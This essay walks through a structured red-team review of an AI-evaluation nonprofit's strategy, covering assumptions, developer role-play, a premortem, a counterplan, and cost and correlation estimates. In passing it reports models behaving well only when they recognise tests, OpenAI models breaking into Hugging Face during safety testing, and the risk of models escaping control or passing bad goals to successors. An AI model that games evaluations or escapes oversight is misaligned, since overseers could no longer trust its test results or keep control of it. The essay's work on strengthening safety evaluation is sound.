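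| Part of the review | Backed by | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| A sponsor with power to change the plan | Case reports | 1 |
| A written question | Doctrine alone | 1 |
| Six reviewers, including people who reject the strategy | Experiment for sincere dissent, doctrine alone for the number | 4 |
| An assumptions review | Doctrine alone | 7 |
| A red cell playing a developer, then a government | Case reports | 4 |
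| A premortem | Experiment | 2 |
| A counterplan from opposite assumptions | Experiment | 7 |
| A written reply to each finding | Doctrine alone | 3 |
| A date for checking what changed | Doctrine alone | 1 |
| Total | | 30 |

"Experiment" means researchers have tested the technique on some task, such as a business case or a torpedo project, but not on a nonprofit's strategy. Nobody has tested all nine parts together.

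The sponsor is the chair of the nonprofit's board. The director could change the plan more quickly, but she wrote it. Before the review starts, the board agrees to move staff and money if the findings justify it.

The chair asks, "Will our tests lead a developer to delay an unsafe release within three years, and if not, what should we do instead?" *A Simple Handbook for Non-Traditional Red Teaming* (Kardos and Dexter, 2017), written for Australia's defence department, lists clarity about what is being tested as one of four critical aspects of successful red teaming.

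Four of the six reviewers are a former release manager at an AI company, a civil servant, an evaluator from another group and a product-safety inspector who has never worked on AI. The other two sincerely reject the strategy. One thinks evaluations draw money and people away from the fight for binding laws, as an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, argues in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*. The other thinks holding back a public release can make the world less safe, as *Beware delaying public deployment*, from the AI Futures Project's notes blog, argues.

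### What the assumptions review finds

The reviewers ask for evidence for each of the five steps in turn. For the first, they use a list of assumptions from *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), which argues that regulators should make developers state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. Three of these are that somebody has thought of all the important ways a model could cause harm, that the proxy task (a stand-in for the dangerous one) measures the right ability, and that the testers got the model to do its best. The nonprofit has checked its proxy tasks with experts but has not tried very hard to draw out the model's full ability, so the reviewers rate this step as caveated.

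They also rate the second step, in which the developer runs the test, as caveated. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. Testers often share a single connection with a usage cap, so they can't run large tests in time. A developer may therefore run a version of the nonprofit's test that is too small to find anything.

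An unsafe model may also pass if it behaves well only during tests. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are learning to recognize when they are being evaluated. Such a pass would falsely reassure the developer, which is worse than having no result. The reviewers rate this step as unsupported until the nonprofit can show that its test catches models trained to hide an ability.

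The ControlAI adviser knows of no external evaluation that led anyone to block, postpone or constrain a model. But developers and governments do sometimes hold models back. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, by about June 2026 Anthropic had kept its Claude Mythos model from the public for four months, and the US government had restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These cases show that delays are possible, but not that a small nonprofit's test could cause one.

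Laws might help, although the adviser criticizes Apollo Research for assuming that regulations will require independent audits and then action after a worrying result. The adviser's claim that no such regulation exists goes too far. Readers pointed to several AI laws, and one noted that a European code of practice requires external evaluations for systemic risks. California also requires large developers to publish a report on risk assessments and outside evaluators' involvement before they release a frontier model. But a duty to test or publish is weaker than a duty to delay, so the reviewers rate this step as unsupported and halve its probability.

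The staff had thought least about the last step. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, says public release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model can already do harm during training or internal tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo Research has an interest in making this claim because it wants to work inside developers, but the order of events supports the claim.

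The nonprofit has never said which harm it wants to prevent. The estimate of 0.7 for the last step may be fair if the harm is criminals using a public model to attack hospitals, but it is much too high if the harm is a model escaping its developer's control before release.

### Playing the developer

Two reviewers now play a developer whose competitor will launch a model next week, and two staff members play the nonprofit. To prepare, the players use a UK Ministry of Defence framework for working out an adversary's likely behaviour from its conditions, beliefs, motives and values. The developer is short of time and money, believes it is more careful than its competitor, wants to stay in the lead and values its reputation for safety.

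The nonprofit reports that the model broke into a test network. The developer thanks the nonprofit, adds a filter and keeps its launch date. When the nonprofit says it will publish the result, the developer points to their contract. This move is realistic, since METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. The nonprofit could still end the relationship, but then it would have no models to test. As Chan told Axios, evaluators depend on voluntary access and "have to stay on their good side".

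The staff learn that they negotiated too late. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes how companies use safety policies to set conditional red lines, capabilities that should trigger stronger precautions. The nonprofit's contract has nothing like this. Before its next test, the nonprofit should ask the developer to write down which result would make it delay, and get the right to publish if the developer goes ahead anyway.

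In a second round, a reviewer plays a government official who can restrict a release. She asks when she will get the results, and the staff realize that nobody planned to send them to her.

The players may have been more cynical than a real developer would be, so the nonprofit shouldn't change its probability estimates because of one game. But its contract is missing those terms regardless of how realistic the players were.

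### Imagining failure, and a rival plan

For the premortem, everyone imagines that it is October 2029 and no developer has ever delayed a release because of the nonprofit's tests. The group then collects reasons for the failure. In the UK Ministry of Defence's version, the group also traces each reason back through earlier causes until it reaches a decision that the planners control.

One reviewer says the cybersecurity test was too easy, so every model passed it and developers stopped paying attention. It was too easy because the nonprofit had spread its budget over six capabilities and could not afford harder tasks. The board is due to make that budget decision next month. The cost is realistic. A hard test of this kind needs unpublished software vulnerabilities, and one evaluator told Axios that a single one can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so ten could cost as much as a million dollars.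 The nonprofit may have to limit itself to two capabilities in order to test them well.

Two reviewers then spend two days on a counterplan. The nonprofit had assumed that the main danger starts when the public gets access to a model, so the reviewers assume it starts when the developer's own staff begin using it. They take their argument from *Beware delaying public deployment*, which warns that a developer can use a new model internally to build its successor, and that if the first model has bad goals, it may pass them on. By the time anyone tests the successor for release, it may be too late to intervene. Holding models back from the public also makes it harder for everyone else to see what is coming, and concentrates power in the company. The essay therefore opposes delaying public release unless the developer also slows down development and internal use.

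Under the counterplan, the nonprofit would stop building tests for finished models and place its staff inside a developer to test models during training. Such placements became more realistic in late 2026. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers access close to that of its own employees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but said they fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised. One of the four assessors, Apollo Research, was to send a team of six for four months. A group of 20 would have to commit nearly a third of its staff to do the same, with no guarantee that a developer would let them in.

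In the debate, the two sides find that they disagree mostly about which harm matters. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that a delay probably reduces misuse by outsiders in the short term, and its author is far from confident about the rest. The staff could take an option neither side had proposed, which is to keep one test for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and offer the rest of their time to a developer for testing during training.

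### Written replies and a date

The director has to answer every finding in writing, and the chair decides whether each answer is good enough. Two of the invented replies read:

> Finding: No developer has told us what result would make it delay a release.
>
> Reply: I accept this finding. We will not start any new test for a developer until it has named a threshold in writing. I will ask all three developers by 1 March. If none agrees, I will bring the board a new plan.

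> Finding: We should stop testing finished models.
>
> Reply: We reject this finding for biological misuse, where the danger comes mainly from public access. We accept it for loss of control. By 1 April, two engineers will move to work on tests for use during training.

Both replies include something that another person can check. The chair should send back any reply that doesn't, such as "We will reflect on this."

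The board asks one of the reviewers who rejected the strategy to do the check on 1 June. He looks at whether the developers named a threshold, whether the engineers moved and whether anybody changed the contract. If all three developers said no and the nonprofit is still building tests for them, the review has failed, even if its report was good.

### What would repay 30 days

Twenty people working 200 days a year provide 4,000 person-days, so a 30-day review takes 0.75 per cent of the nonprofit's annual capacity. Assume that the good it does is proportional to the time it has left and to the plan's chance of success. The review breaks even if it improves that chance by a proportion g, where

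(1 − 0.0075) × (1 + g) = 1

This makes g about 0.76 per cent. The plan's chance of success would have to rise from 11.76 to 11.85 per cent, an improvement too small to detect.

Many reviews will change nothing, so the ones that do must improve plans enough to justify all the reviews. If one review in ten leads to a better plan, that plan's chance of success must be about 8 per cent higher in relative terms, which means rising from 11.8 to 12.7 per cent. Larger improvements can be rarer. If the plan actually has a 6 per cent chance and the review leads the nonprofit to one with a 9 per cent chance, that is a relative gain of 50 per cent, and one such result in 65 reviews would be enough.

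Learning that the chance is 6 per cent and not 12 helps the nonprofit only if it then does something different.

The review can also make the plan worse, and this could easily do more harm than the loss of staff time. If in one review out of 25 a persuasive critic convinces the organization to adopt a plan half as good as the one it had, the average loss is 2 per cent of the plan's value, more than twice the loss from the staff time used. Requiring the counterplan to go through its own assumptions review would reduce that risk. The calculation shows that a review doesn't need to achieve much to be worthwhile, but the experiments can't show whether a real review achieves even that much.

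### Slow and ambiguous feedback

An AI safety organization could wait years and still not know whether its plan worked, whereas a military staff may learn within days. CREST's *Why evaluation is vital* describes the same problem in counterterrorism, where results can take years to appear and many other influences make it hard to isolate the effect of one policy. In AI safety, even the risk itself is hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no agreed way to test whether more capable systems would work against the people controlling them.

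The nonprofit can check its earlier steps sooner. Suppose the reviewers think it equally likely that the true chance of a delay is 0.5 or 0.25. If three alarming results then lead to no delays, they should put the chance that the lower figure is right at

0.75³ / (0.75³ + 0.5³) = 0.77

That is useful to know, but if the test produces one alarming result a year, the organization will need three years to find out. Asking developers to name a threshold gives an answer within weeks, so there is good reason to do it first. For the last step, there is no known way to tell whether a delay prevented a disaster.

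### Shared funders and friendships

AI safety is a small field, and reviewers may depend on the same funder as the nonprofit or hope to work there. The ControlAI adviser lists people who moved between evaluation groups and AI companies, and notes that Apollo Research's early funder had also funded OpenAI. Some readers objected that this was guilt by association and that critics should look at what organizations do. The objection is reasonable when applied to individuals, especially since few people understand the technology. But friends who have read the same essays may make the same mistakes even if they are honest.

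We can estimate what that costs. If the reviewers' errors have a correlation of r, the average of n estimates is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, six reviewers are worth 1.7. Adding more people from the same circle hardly helps, because even a hundred of them would be worth less than two.

The nonprofit should therefore find at least two reviewers from outside the field, like the product-safety inspector it found. It should also pay every reviewer a fixed fee before they report, ask them to declare their grants and friendships, and collect their estimates privately before they meet. Outsiders will need more time to understand the plan, and some of their objections will be naive.

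### Confidential plans

The nonprofit can show reviewers its own budget and strategy under a nondisclosure agreement. Publishing the findings is harder, but evaluators have developed terms it could borrow. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each participating company, which then approved what METR could disclose. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, lets OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential information, but not of findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo Research can also explain how any removals affect its conclusions. The nonprofit could give its reviewers the same right.

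Even with good terms, readers may not get to see the most important part of a report. Anthropic redacted a METR report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk. The nonprofit also holds secrets that belong to developers, such as why one of them ignored a result, and it can ask for permission to share them. If the developer refuses, the reviewers have to judge the weakest step without the best evidence, however the review is designed.

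### Critics who reject the mission

The ControlAI adviser shares many evaluators' goal of preventing human extinction but thinks evaluations are a bad way to achieve it. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary disagrees with the goal. Both might tell the nonprofit to close, but only the adviser's reasons bear directly on whether its plan will work. The chair can ask every reviewer to answer her question as if the goal were right, and to put objections to the goal in a separate section. The board should read that section too, since the goal might be wrong.

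One reader complained that the adviser had not tried hard enough to describe evaluations as the people who work on them see them. An organization could address this by having each critic, before criticizing the plan, write a paragraph explaining why a sensible person might support it, and revise the paragraph until the director agrees that it is fair. This takes an hour, though nobody seems to have tested whether it improves the criticism.

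The adviser also recommends that funders and staff consider ControlAI instead, which is the kind of interest a critic should declare.

### Urgency

Many people in AI safety believe they have little time. METR estimated in late 2026 that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. CREST observes that public and political pressure leads governments to rush counterterrorism policies that rest on untested assumptions. A nonprofit that expects a dangerous model soon could easily rush its own strategy without testing the assumptions behind it.

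The staff can keep working while the review runs, and 30 person-days fit into about two weeks. The best time for the review is just before a hard-to-reverse decision, such as hiring ten engineers or signing a three-year contract. If a developer offers access to a model for only four days, the nonprofit should accept the offer and review the plan afterwards.

When a big decision can't wait, the nonprofit could hold a one-day version with a premortem in the morning and one sincere critic in the afternoon, followed by written replies. This keeps two of the three parts that have experimental support, but leaves out the counterplan and the search for missing evidence. With this version, the nonprofit would probably have noticed that the contract had no threshold, but it might well have missed the deeper question of whether public release is the right thing to delay.
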